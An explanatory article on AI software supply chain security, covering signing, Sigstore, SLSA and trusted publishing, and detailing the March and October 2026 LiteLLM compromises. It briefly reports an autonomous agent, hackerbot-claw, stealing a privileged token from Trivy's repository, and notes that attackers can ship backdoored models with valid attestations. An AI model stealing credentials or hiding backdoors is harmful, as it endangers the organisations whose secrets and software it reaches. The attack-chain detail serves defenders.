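# Software supply chain security for AI systems and its convergence with identity and trust

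## How trust in the parts of an AI system is established

Software supply chain security is the branch of computer security that deals with who writes the pieces of software, which machines put them together, and how the result reaches the people who run it. A program's software supply chain is every component, person, account and machine that contributes to it before it runs. Most of the contributors are strangers to the program's developers. The company Synopsys has estimated that open-source components make up about 80% of the code in a typical codebase, a figure that *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) cites to show how much of their code developers take from others.

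An attacker can reach a well-defended organisation through something the organisation installs. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), gives the SolarWinds attack of 2020 as an example. Intruders planted malicious code in the update process of a piece of network software, and the updates opened backdoors in thousands of companies and in the US government.

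AI systems face the same supply chain risks as ordinary software, but they also have parts that ordinary software lacks, such as model weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) and the datasets behind them. Defenders use cryptography to check these parts, and much of the checking concerns who published a part and whether they had permission to. Logins and permissions have long belonged to a separate field, identity and access management. People disagree about how far that field has merged with supply chain security.

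### What an AI system contains, and who controls it

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) divides the supply chain into four layers: data acquisition, model training, inference, and a shared substrate of build systems, containers and monitoring software that underlies the other three. Inference is the running of a finished model together with its prompts, document searches and tools. Each layer produces artifacts, which are files or bundles that someone publishes and others use. The table lists the main parts, following the paper's account, and the parties able to change each one.

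| Part | What it is | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Code packages | Libraries that developers install from a registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript | The maintainers, anyone holding their credentials, the registry's operator |
| Model weights | Learned parameters, distributed as checkpoint files | The organisation that trained them, and anyone who uploads a fine-tuned or compressed copy |
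| Datasets | Text, images, labels and human ratings | The outside sources, the annotators, the team that cleans the data |
| Model hubs | Registries for weights and datasets, such as Hugging Face | The hub's operator, and each uploader for their own pages |
| Gateways | Network software that routes each request to a model version | Whoever operates the service |
| Agent tools | Outside services that a model can call, each with a manifest declaring its inputs and outputs | The tool's publisher |
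| Hosted models | Models that customers reach only over the network | The provider alone |

A company has more control over some parts of an AI system than others. If it keeps a copy of a package, it can go back to last month's version, but a customer of a hosted model cannot return to a version the provider has stopped serving. Gateways need particular care because an edit to a routing rule can send users to a different model without changing any model file.

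To measure the scale, Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects, with at least one for every role in their scheme and documented production use for each. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which bring in others for a total of 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. For every line in the 48 chosen projects, dependencies that nobody on the team chose add nearly four more. The stack is a composite, not any one company's system, and it leaves out the indirect dependencies of C and C++ components, so the count is probably low for what it covers.

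### Digests, signatures, certificates and tokens

A digest is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file. The common algorithm SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing a single byte yields an unrelated digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same digest. A developer who has the right digest from a source she trusts can therefore check the file she received by computing its digest and comparing the two.

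A model's name does not guarantee which version of the model a file contains. Engineers often quantize a model, storing its numbers at lower precision to save memory. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that the quantized version tends to circulate under the original's name, although it computes slightly different answers. The two files have different digests, so comparing digests distinguishes them.

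A digest does not show where a file came from. An attacker who can replace a file on a download page can often replace the digest beside it. To address this, the publisher signs the digest with a secret private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key approved that digest. The method is decades old; Microsoft announced Authenticode, its signing system for Windows programs, in 1996.

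A public key is only a number, so somebody has to connect it to a person or an organisation. A certificate authority does this by signing a certificate, a statement that the key belongs to a given identity for a given period.

A token is a string that grants access to whoever presents it, and it can remain valid for minutes or for years. A maintainer may use a token to upload a package to PyPI, and the registry treats whoever presents that token as the maintainer. This step is authentication, which establishes who is making the request. The next step is authorization, in which the registry checks whether that party may publish this particular package. Because the registry identifies the party only by the token, a thief with a copy passes both steps.

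Long-lived signing keys have a similar weakness and are also a nuisance to manage. Publishers have to store the private keys safely, distribute the public keys, and convince everyone to switch when a key leaks. Hugging Face lets uploaders sign their work with GPG, an older key-based tool. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that few do, and think the difficulty of managing keys is the likely reason.

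### Signing without a long-lived key

Sigstore, an open-source project with backing from Google, Red Hat and others, replaces the stored key with a login. Take a project whose release pipeline, the automated system that builds and publishes its software, runs on GitHub. Signing then goes like this:

1. The pipeline obtains an identity token from GitHub through OpenID Connect, the protocol behind many "log in with Google" buttons. The token states which repository and which workflow are running. This is a workload identity, one that belongs to a running program. A person signing by hand logs in instead, and the token carries an email address.
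2. The signing program creates a fresh key pair in memory. It sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the identity. According to Sigstore's *Fulcio* documentation, the certificate lasts 10 minutes. Fulcio also enters it in a public log of certificates.
4. The signing program signs the artifact's digest and throws the private key away.
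5. It sends the digest, signature and certificate to Rekor, a transparency log. Anyone can read such a log, and its operator can add entries but cannot alter old ones unnoticed. Rekor stamps the entry with the time.

Somebody who downloads the artifact next year checks that the signature matches the public key in the certificate, that Sigstore's authority issued the certificate, that the log contains the entry, and that the certificate contains the expected identity. The certificate will have expired long before then, but the timestamp shows that the artifact was signed within the certificate's ten-minute window. Because certificates expire so quickly, nobody needs a system for revoking stolen keys.

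Sigstore largely removes the risk of a stolen signing key, but it makes the security of the login more important. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, Fulcio accepts a valid login token as sufficient proof of identity, so an intruder who takes over the account or the pipeline can obtain a genuine certificate. The certificate will appear in the public log, where the real owner could notice it. But Fulcio does not monitor the log on anyone's behalf, so misuse may go unnoticed if no third party monitors it either.

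### Attestations and build levels

A signature alone shows that the publisher approved a file, but not how the publisher made it. To record that, publishers use attestations, which are signed statements about an artifact. The usual format comes from the in-toto project. Its *Statement layer specification* gives each statement a subject, which lists one or more artifacts by digest, and a predicate, which holds the claim. Two other fields identify the statement's format and the kind of claim. The claim might be that a certain build service produced the file from a certain repository. Verifiers match the subject by digest alone, so the statement still applies if the file is renamed or moved to another server.

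A valid signature on an attestation shows that a configured signer produced the statement and that nobody has altered it since. The statement may still omit relevant facts or contain false claims (Kainan and Hershman, 2026, *Agentic process evidence*).

How much belief a claim deserves depends on who could have forged it, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa") grades exactly this. Its main subject is provenance, the record of where an artifact came from and how its producer built it. SLSA's *Build* track has four levels:

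- **Level 0** requires nothing.
- **Level 1** requires that provenance exists. It helps to catch honest mistakes, such as a release built from the wrong version of the code, but anyone can forge it.
- **Level 2** requires a hosted build platform that generates and signs the provenance itself, which exposes tampering after the build.
- **Level 3** requires a hardened platform. Separate builds cannot influence one another, and the project's own build steps cannot reach the signing secret. A thief with a developer's upload password would then need to break the build platform as well to forge a convincing release.

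Even SLSA Level 3 assumes that the platform operator is honest. SLSA does not cover code quality or producers who deliberately write malware. Each level applies to only one artifact, so a Level 3 package may depend on Level 0 packages.

Google proposed in 2023 to apply the same scheme to AI by treating training as a kind of build, with datasets as the dependencies. With much ordinary software, an outsider can repeat the build and compare digests, and a mismatch reveals tampering. This check does not work for training, because the scheduling of work on the chips and the rounding of numbers vary from run to run, so training a model twice gives two different sets of weights. Cesarano and Monperrus warn that an attacker inside a training cluster could therefore release a backdoored model with valid attestations, and nobody could expose it by training the model again. They write that trust "shifts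 from the artifact to the attestor". SLSA's current levels mean the same for models as for other software, since they do not require repeatable builds, but outsiders cannot check the training independently and have to trust the attestor. Cesarano and Monperrus propose checking digests at every repeatable step, such as cleaning data or converting file formats, and relying on attestation only for the training run.

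### The acceptance rule

These pieces combine into one rule for deciding whether to install something. Suppose a user asks for an artifact by name $n$ and receives a file $f$, together with a signature $s$ over a digest $d$ and a certificate $c$. Then:

$$\text{accept}(f,n) \iff H(f)=d \;\wedge\; \text{Verify}(k_c,s,d) \;\wedge\; \text{id}(c)=i \;\wedge\; (i,n)\in P$$

Here $H$ computes the digest, $k_c$ is the public key in the certificate, and $i$ is the identity the certificate names. The certificate must come from an authority the user trusts and must have been valid at the time of signing. $P$ is the policy, a list of pairs recording which identity may publish which artifact. The formula means that the digest matches, the signature verifies, the certificate names identity $i$, and the policy allows $i$ to publish $n$.

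The verification guidance in SLSA's *Build* track recommends checking the signature and digest first, then whether the verifier trusts the builder, and then whether the provenance shows the expected source repository. Verifiers decide for themselves how much to trust a builder. In SLSA's sample configuration, for example, one builder claims Level 3, but the verifier trusts it only to Level 2.

A shipping company installs a hypothetical package, `tidecalc`, from PyPI. The company's policy has one rule, which is that the release workflow in the project's own repository may publish `tidecalc`. The company receives four deliveries.

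| Delivery | Digest matches | Signature verifies | Identity in certificate | Policy allows it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The genuine release | Yes | Yes | Project's release workflow | Yes | Accept |
| A copy that someone altered on a mirror server | No | Yes | Project's release workflow | Yes | Reject |
| An altered copy that a stranger signed afresh | Yes | Yes | Stranger's email account | No | Reject |
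| A release built after an attacker slipped malicious code into the official repository | Yes | Yes | Project's release workflow | Yes | Accept |

Sigstore issues certificates to anyone with a login, so the stranger's copy comes with a real certificate and a correct signature over a correct digest. Only the policy stops the installation. A company that checked for a valid signature but not for who made it would install this file, so the rule has to include the signer's identity from the start.

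Somebody also has to write $P$, which is harder than the cryptography. SLSA describes three ways to do it. The user can accept the first version seen and raise an alarm when a later one comes from elsewhere, the producer can announce what to expect, or the package's name can contain the address of its source repository, as in the Go programming language. In other systems, the repository or the project controls the list. For example, *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) notes that *The Update Framework* lets a package repository delegate particular packages to particular signing keys. The name $n$ should also include the registry, since two registries can each hold a `tidecalc`. Most ecosystems offer no proof of which registry distributed a file. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) finds that, of the package systems it surveys, only NuGet and Hex address this.

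The malicious release from the official repository passes every test because the formula doesn't check what the code does. In a similar real case, an attacker using the name Jia Tan spent years contributing to xz-utils, a widely used compression tool, became a maintainer, and then signed releases containing a backdoor. RedMonk's *Modern Software Registries are a Trust Service* (2026), by the analyst Kate Holterhoff, treats this as the clearest example of the limits of identity, since the signature was authentic and the signer was the attacker. However, part of the malicious logic was in the release files but not in the public repository, so a policy requiring a hosted build from that repository would probably have refused those files. Jia Tan could still have committed everything to the repository, at a greater risk of somebody reading it, and the release would then have passed every test.

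Four questions cover both what the rule tests and what it leaves open.

- **Is the part unchanged?** The digest settles this.
- **Who vouches for it?** The signature and certificate answer with a name.
- **Was that party entitled to publish it?** The policy answers in the narrow sense of recorded permission. Whether the party deserved the permission is a judgement about people and organisations, and Jia Tan had the permission.
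- **Does it behave as intended?** Nothing in the rule bears on this, and answering it takes testing, review or monitoring.

Google asked similar questions about AI models in its 2023 proposal, including who published a model, whether the publisher is trustworthy, and whether someone could have swapped the file. The later white paper by Chaudhuri and colleagues explicitly leaves the quality of a model's behaviour to other work.

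### One discipline or two

According to the convergence claim, supply chain security and identity management have become one problem, because securing the parts of an AI system now depends on establishing who or what published them, what permissions the publisher had, and whether it should have had them.

PyPI introduced trusted publishing in 2023. Under this system, the registry accepts releases from a named pipeline using short-lived tokens, so there is no stored password to steal. RubyGems followed the same year, and npm, NuGet and Rust's crates.io have since done the same. Holterhoff interprets this as separate ecosystems converging on the same identity mechanisms under pressure from the same attacks. Adoption is still partial. By the end of 2025, a little over 20% of file uploads to PyPI came through trusted publishers, and 17% carried an attestation. Nobody can recompute trained models,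 so trust in them has to depend more on the attestor's standing.

The opposing view is that artifact integrity and access control are separate disciplines that happen to share tools. Access control determines who may act on a system at a given moment, while integrity evidence accompanies a file and can be checked years later on a machine unknown to the publisher. Kalu and Davis defend signing, but they concede that it can be redundant for direct downloads from a well-secured registry, because the registry has already authenticated the publisher. Once the file passes through a mirror, a corporate cache or a memory stick into an offline network, the registry's controls no longer apply and only the signature remains. If each method can work where the other is absent, they appear to be separate methods.

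One of SLSA's design principles, "Trust code, not individuals", similarly calls for tracing software back to source that people can inspect, so that less depends on the character of whoever holds upload rights. SLSA also recommends explicit attestations over inferences from how someone has configured a system's permissions, on the ground that such configurations are almost impossible to keep right. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a cross-company group, also separates its work on supply chains from its work on the design of AI agents, though how a group organises its work is weak evidence about the nature of the problems.

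SLSA still relies on identity. It shifts trust from many thousands of developers to a small number of build platforms, but a verifier must still know which platform signed and whether to believe it. A defender of the two-discipline view could accept this but reply that the policy $P$ is an input, so one team can decide who belongs on the list, using interviews, contracts and login rules, while another checks files against it, and neither needs the other's skills.

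The disagreement matters in practice because the two views predict different failures. If supply chain security and identity management are separate disciplines, most incidents should involve either altered files, which better integrity checks would catch, or stolen access, which better access control would prevent. If they have converged, the worst incidents should involve unaltered files with valid signatures from a party that should not have been able to publish them, and fixing these should require changes in both disciplines at once. An incident in which an authorized publisher releases something harmful would be evidence against relying on either discipline.

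## The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026 and its stolen publishing token

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway for language models. A company can send all its requests to LiteLLM in one format, and LiteLLM forwards each one to the right model provider. It supports more than 100 providers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Forcepoint details TeamPCP supply chain attack* (2026). The gateway needs the company's API key for each provider, which the provider uses to identify and bill the company. Someone who breaks into the gateway gets all of those keys, and often the company's cloud credentials too. LiteLLM is also widely used, with 114 million downloads from PyPI in the 30 days to 5 December 2026, according to pepy.tech's *litellm* page.

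On 24 March 2026 a criminal group known as TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, using the project's publishing credentials. The group had broken into a general-purpose security tool that LiteLLM and many other projects used. Trend Micro concluded that the campaign did not specifically target AI.

### From a security scanner to LiteLLM's token

The tool was Trivy, Aqua Security's free scanner for known software vulnerabilities. Many projects run Trivy automatically in their release pipelines, where it can often read whatever the rest of the build can.

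In late February 2026, an intruder exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's GitHub repository and stole a privileged access token. The workflow used the `pull_request_target` trigger, which can let a workflow run with the project's own privileges even when an outsider proposed the change that triggered it. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes this theft to an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw and only the later attacks to TeamPCP.

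Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March, but some of the old ones still worked, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026) explains that Aqua did not revoke all the old credentials at once. The replacement took a few days, during which anyone with a token that still worked could have used it to read the new secrets as Aqua created them.

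On 19 March the attacker used the surviving access to publish a malicious Trivy release, version 0.69.4, and also tampered with trivy-action, an add-on that runs Trivy inside GitHub pipelines. Most pipelines choose a version of an add-on by its tag, a label that the repository's owner can move to different code. The attacker moved 76 of trivy-action's 77 tags to malicious code, so pipelines that nobody had edited began to run it. The malicious script stole credentials before running the real scan, so users saw the results they expected.

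Aqua found that the attacker had copied the author names, dates and messages of the original code changes onto the forged ones. The forgeries were missing the GitHub signatures that the originals had, so a signature check would have exposed them. However, a pipeline that follows a tag does not check signatures.

LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three weaknesses in their own pipeline:

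- The pipeline did not specify which version of Trivy to install.
- All the steps of the build shared one environment.
- That environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and to container registries.

The scanner could read LiteLLM's PyPI publishing token, although it had no need to publish anything. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the scanning job could access more than 230 secrets.

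The exact route of the attack is less certain than most accounts suggest. Boost Security inspected a sample of LiteLLM's build logs from 19 to 24 March and found that every run in it had installed Trivy 0.69.3, which was clean. Another job or a developer's machine may have run the poisoned version. The threat intelligence company CloudSEK (2026) writes that LiteLLM's build installed the poisoned Trivy from the system's package manager and then published the malicious releases itself. The sampled logs count against the claim about the package manager. The claim about publishing conflicts with LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), which reports that the attacker bypassed the pipeline and uploaded the releases directly to PyPI. The official advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), likewise records a token exposed through Trivy, followed by two uploads.

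The LiteLLM compromise involved failures of both access control and artifact integrity, and either would have done much less harm without the other. PyPI accepted the uploads because the token was valid and had permission to publish LiteLLM. Keeping the token away from the scanner would have prevented the uploads, which supports treating access control and artifact integrity as separate disciplines. But the token was exposed because a build ran a scanner without checking that it was the right one, which is an integrity failure.

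### The two releases and their discovery

Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC and contained malicious code that ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later and added a `.pth` file. Python processes such files whenever it starts, so the code ran with every Python program in that environment, even those that didn't use LiteLLM. The malware collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, encrypted them, and sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own.

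The malware was discovered because of a bug. Its startup file launched another Python process, which ran the startup file again, and the cycle repeated. An engineer at the company FutureSearch found his laptop frozen with about 11,000 processes running. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), he had not chosen to install LiteLLM, but a plugin in his code editor depended on it, and the editor had fetched the newest version.

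He investigated with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The transcript in FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) shows that the agent first attributed the problem to a runaway loop in its own tools and classified the suspicious pattern as not malware. The agent identified the malicious file about half an hour into the session, and the engineer emailed PyPI at 11:58.

By then, or soon after, the attackers also controlled Dholakia's GitHub account. At 12:49 they used it to close the public warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page, which made it look as if the maintainer had dismissed the warning. Boost Security found that 293 of the 334 comments on the warning were stock phrases such as "Thanks, that helped!", posted from accounts that mostly seemed to belong to real developers.

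### How many people installed them

PyPI's *Incident Report* gives the fullest figures. The first malware report arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined the package 2 hours 32 minutes after the upload. In that time, users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times.

LiteLLM says the packages were live for about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads. Both windows are hard to reconcile with FutureSearch's record, in which the engineer downloaded a fresh copy of the malware from PyPI at 11:58, 79 minutes after the first upload. PyPI's first report also came at 79 minutes. PyPI carried out the quarantine, and its longer figure fits the other evidence better.

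PyPI also estimates that 40 to 50% of all LiteLLM installations at the time were unpinned, meaning that the installer was free to take the newest version. The reasoning is simple. Nobody could have asked in advance for a version that did not exist that morning, so each malicious download came from an installer that chose its own version. Users normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week. A week has 10,080 minutes, which gives about 1,700 installations a minute, and the packages were live for 152 minutes:

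$$\frac{119{,}000}{1{,}700 \times 152} = \frac{119{,}000}{258{,}400} \approx 46\%$$

The estimate is 53% if there were 15 million installations a week and 39% if there were 20 million. Both figures assume traffic that Tuesday morning matched the weekly average. One automated build system can download the same package many times a day, so 119,000 downloads does not mean 119,000 infected machines.

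### Who lost credentials

For months, nobody outside the group could say which organisations had lost data. In August 2026, CloudSEK published a list of more than 2,500 companies and put the number of potentially exposed build pipelines at 434,000. It had obtained records of the stolen data through its intelligence sources and matched them to organisations. The list includes Cisco, Siemens, FedEx and Deloitte. CloudSEK warns that a match shows exposure but does not prove that anyone broke into the company or used its credentials.

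The figure of 434,000 is probably a count of files. The security company Hudson Rock obtained a 153-gigabyte archive of the stolen data, and InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) reports that the archive contained 433,909 files. Hudson Rock attributed 118,829 of them to 2,488 corporate domains. Each of these attributed files is a dump from a machine running a build, and one pipeline can produce many such dumps, so the number of distinct pipelines is likely far below 434,000.

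The poisoned Trivy scanner accounts for most of the known exposure, although the headlines named LiteLLM. SOCRadar examined the dates on 2,188 organisations' records and found that 2,085 of the organisations, or 95%, had data in the collection before 24 March, when the malicious LiteLLM versions came out. The other 103 appear only on that day. The earliest record dates from 19 March, 22 minutes after the attacker began moving Trivy's tags.

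Absence from the list is weak evidence that an organisation was unaffected. In *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies*, paddo (2026) points out that the list comes from stolen data recovered from one group of attackers, and that many of the files contain working passwords but nothing that identifies their owner. According to paddo, how long the package was live matters less than how long the stolen credentials remain valid, because a cloud key with no expiry date still works months later unless somebody replaces it.

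### How one theft leads to the next

Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages whose names imitate popular ones, and the attacker has to hope someone installs them. PyPI describes the March attacks as a different kind, in which the attacker adds malware to a package that people already use. The malware searches developers' machines for publishing tokens. The attacker can use each token to poison another package and steal more tokens from its users.

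The LiteLLM compromise was part of this cycle. PyPI traces a malicious release of telnyx, another widely used package, to the same Trivy compromise. The stolen data could enable many more attacks. SOCRadar found AWS keys from 321 organisations, OpenAI keys from 157, and tokens from 55 for Docker, a system for distributing container images. It also saw a broker offering the data for sale on Telegram.

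On 11 May 2026 TeamPCP launched a wave of attacks that researchers named Mini Shai-Hulud. The group published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including `mistralai`, which programs use to call models from the French company Mistral AI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the group published version 2.4.6 of `mistralai`, which Mistral had never released. When a program loaded this version on a Linux machine, the package downloaded a second file called `transformers.pyz`, a name similar to that of Hugging Face's popular `transformers` library. That file stole cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and pipeline tokens, which could be used in further attacks. LiteLLM was not affected because its code calls Mistral's service directly and does not use the package.

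The same group carried out the March and May attacks and stole the same kind of data, but this does not establish that a token stolen in March enabled the attack on Mistral. At least one May victim, the JavaScript project TanStack, lost control of its releases in a different way.

### Trusted publishing

The obvious way to break the cycle is to leave no publishing token on the machine for malware to find. Trusted publishing does this by having the pipeline prove its identity afresh for each release. With GitHub and PyPI it works as follows:

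1. A maintainer tells PyPI once which repository and which workflow file may publish the package. The maintainer can also name a GitHub "environment", a setting that can require a person to approve each release.
2. When a release begins, the workflow obtains an identity token from GitHub, the same kind that Sigstore accepts for signing.
3. The workflow sends the token to PyPI. PyPI checks GitHub's signature on it and compares the repository and workflow in the token with those the maintainer registered.
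4. If they match, PyPI issues an upload token that expires within minutes.
5. The workflow uploads the release. It can attach an attestation of where the release came from, so that users can notice a later release that came from somewhere else.

The maintainer should then delete any old upload tokens, since a thief could still use those.

LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing after the attack. It could not have done so earlier without changing platforms, because its builds ran on CircleCI and PyPI supports trusted publishing only from GitHub, GitLab, Google Cloud and ActiveState. Dholakia and Jaff moved the publishing step to GitHub and separated it from testing and scanning.

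FutureSearch argues that trusted publishing would have prevented the March attack. Trusted publishing would have blocked the attack in the form it took, since the scanner would have found no PyPI token to steal. But LiteLLM's build environment also contained GitHub tokens, and within about two hours of the first upload the attackers were using Dholakia's GitHub account. They might have used that access to start a release through the approved workflow. Requiring someone to approve releases would have helped only if the approver's account was still secure.

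The attack on TanStack in May shows that this worry is realistic. In six minutes an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* (2026) quotes the project as saying that "No npm tokens were stolen". The attacker had used `pull_request_target`, the trigger behind the first Trivy theft, and planted malicious files in the project's build cache. Code running inside the pipeline then read the workflow's short-lived identity token from memory. npm authenticated the malicious releases through TanStack's trusted-publisher arrangement, according to Adlam's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages With Signed Malware* (2026).

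A token that expires in minutes is of little use to a thief who collects passwords and sorts through them later, but an attacker already inside the pipeline can use it right away. The TanStack attack supports the convergence claim better than the March attack on LiteLLM does, because the registry correctly identified a pipeline that had permission to publish but was under an intruder's control. In October 2026, LiteLLM's own pipeline similarly built, signed and published a malicious release.

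### Lock files

Users can also protect themselves with a lock file, which lists the exact version of every package an application uses and the digest of each file. The installer then refuses anything else. A developer who created a lock file before 24 March and did not regenerate it during the attack would have kept the old version of LiteLLM. LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected because its build also specified fixed versions. PyPI warns that the command `pip freeze` does not produce a real lock file, since it records version numbers without digests.

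Most packages that depend on LiteLLM had no such protection. FutureSearch looked up the 2,337 packages on PyPI that list it as a direct dependency and checked which LiteLLM versions each would accept.

| Versions of LiteLLM accepted | Packages | Could install the malware |
|---|---|---|
| Any version | 283 | Yes |
| Any version above a minimum | 1,388 | Yes |
| A range that includes 1.82.7 or 1.82.8 | 383 | Yes |
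| A range that stops short of them | 74 | No |
| One exact, safe version | 209 | No |

In all, 88% of the packages would have allowed a malicious version. This does not necessarily mean their authors were careless. Library authors usually accept a range of versions, because a library that requires one exact version of LiteLLM will conflict with any other library that requires a different one. An author's lock file does not protect people who install the library, because it applies only to the author's own builds, and their installs can use any version the published range permits.

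Pinning to a version number is also weak protection if the publisher can change what the number refers to. Pipelines pinned to a trivy-action tag still ran the malware, because the attacker had moved the tag to it. Aqua now advises users to name the full commit hash, a digest of the code and its history, which no one can point at different code. Even with digests, a lock file generated on the morning of the attack would have recorded the malware's digest as the correct one.

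### Cooldowns and late security patches

Lock files don't specify when to accept a new version. A dependency cooldown makes the installer ignore any release younger than a set age, such as three days. The installer uv supports this through its `exclude-newer` setting, and PyPI announced a similar setting for pip in its report. PyPI quarantined the malicious LiteLLM versions in 2 hours 32 minutes and the telnyx release in 3 hours 42 minutes, so even a one-day cooldown would have blocked both.

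Delaying installation relies on somebody else finding the malware during the wait. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from users, and FutureSearch noticed the attack only because an editor plugin installed the new version six minutes after its release. If everyone waited three days, fewer attacks would be discovered by accident, and detection would depend more on the researchers who scan new uploads. Malware that did not crash the machine might also have taken longer to find.

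A cooldown's larger drawback is that it delays fixes as well as malware. In April 2026 LiteLLM disclosed a flaw in how its gateway checked API keys. Penligent reports that the security company Sysdig saw attackers trying to exploit the flaw about 36 hours after the advisory had spread widely. If a fix and its advisory come out together and attacks begin 36 hours later, a user with a three-day cooldown would remain vulnerable for another day and a half.

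PyPI therefore recommends combining cooldowns with a scanner for known vulnerabilities. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose updates to a project's dependencies, exempt security updates from the cooldown by default. The exemption works only if somebody has published an advisory, so a fix released without one has to wait out the cooldown.

LiteLLM now considers it risky to publish a patch, even promptly, because attackers can use AI agents to work out from the patch how to exploit the flaw. In the autumn of 2026 it opened a private registry that gives organisations the fixes for its most severe flaws before it publishes them. People who install LiteLLM from PyPI see those fixes at the same time as attackers, so for them the risks of a cooldown with no exemption for security updates outweigh the benefits.

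## The LiteLLM compromise of October 2026 and its validly signed malware

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after the March attack. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* describes the main changes besides trusted publishing. The company moved releases to a separate repository from the one where engineers test the code, to make release credentials harder to reach. It made its release tags on Docker Hub immutable, so nobody can point the label of a published version at different contents. It also began to sign its container images, the ready-to-run bundles in which users can install the gateway. It used Cosign, Sigstore's signing program, with a stored private key instead of the short-lived certificates that Sigstore can issue.

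Another rule required an authorized engineer to start each release and a special account, locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, to then approve it.

On 21 October 2026 this pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0. The attacker did not take over anyone's PyPI account, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*.

### A leaked key that still worked in October

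The attack began with the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool that the company used to run coding agents in the cloud. The platform needed access to GitHub because the agents filed pull requests. LiteLLM gave it a token that the owner of the company's GitHub organisation had obtained through GitHub's command-line program. The company had not set up a separate account for the agents or limited what the token could do.

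On 27 May, a configuration file containing the platform's master key was added to a public repository. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) reports that LiteLLM quickly noticed the error, overwrote the change and identified the exposed keys as needing revocation. However, nobody revoked the master key. An overwritten change on GitHub can remain available to anyone who has its address, and the report links to this one.

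The key still worked 136 days later, on 10 October, when the attacker used it to enter the platform and take the owner's GitHub token. That token gave control over every repository in the organisation. Later that day the attacker added workflows to temporary branches of LiteLLM's repositories. These workflows collected any secrets the company's automated builds could read, including the GitHub tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. LiteLLM had removed the PyPI token from its builds after March, but the builds could still read personal GitHub tokens.

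The attacker deleted the records of both runs within minutes. Zanki (2026) still uncovered the workflows in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, but only after the malicious release came out. The rest of the timeline comes mostly from The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens and Hijack Release* (2026).

| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
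|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides the release repository's protections and makes the pipeline fetch its code from `Berri-AI/litellm`, a lookalike of the real `BerriAI/litellm` |
| 11:39 | The pipeline publishes version 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The pipeline publishes the container images |
| 11:53 | The attacker begins deleting the records of the pipeline's runs |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
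| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the release |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the malicious images on Docker Hub |

LiteLLM's first explanation was partly wrong. On the day of the attack, the company suspected that the tokens had leaked through the logs of an internal LiteLLM server exposed to the internet, and Cornelißen reported this as unconfirmed. Two days later, Jensen and Wang replaced that account with the one about the unrevoked key.

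### Why the defences gave way

GitHub's two-factor login did not help. It requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, and GitHub asks for proof again before certain sensitive changes. A command-line token is exempt from both checks because GitHub issues it after its owner has passed the two-factor check, so GitHub treats anyone with a copy of the token as having passed it too.

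The restrictions on the release repository initially stopped the attacker, who tried to submit the new source address as an ordinary proposed change but could not get the approval needed to merge it. The attacker then used the owner's token to disable the restrictions and pushed the change directly. Jensen and Wang describe this as the noisier option, since overrides stand out in an organisation's audit log.

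A conspicuous log entry is useful only if somebody sees it in time. The attacker changed the pipeline between 3:08 and 4:08 a.m. California time, and the release came out at 4:39. If overriding the release repository's rules had set off an alarm that woke an engineer, there would have been about 30 to 90 minutes to stop the release. Instead, LiteLLM learned of the attack shortly before 6 a.m. It then took longer to clean up Docker Hub than PyPI because it had to wake the people with access.

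LiteLLM had temporarily loosened its approval rule that week so that any two engineers could start and approve a release between them, because it wanted to release more often and add bug fixes to older versions. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. This satisfied the rule because the check could only confirm that two accounts were used, not that two people were using them.

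Keeping the rule requiring the office device would probably not have prevented the attack. Jensen and Wang concede that an organisation's owner could have loosened or removed the requirement. They think the attacker used separate engineers' tokens mainly to avoid attracting attention. The requirement would have forced the attacker to override one more control, which would have given somebody another chance to notice.

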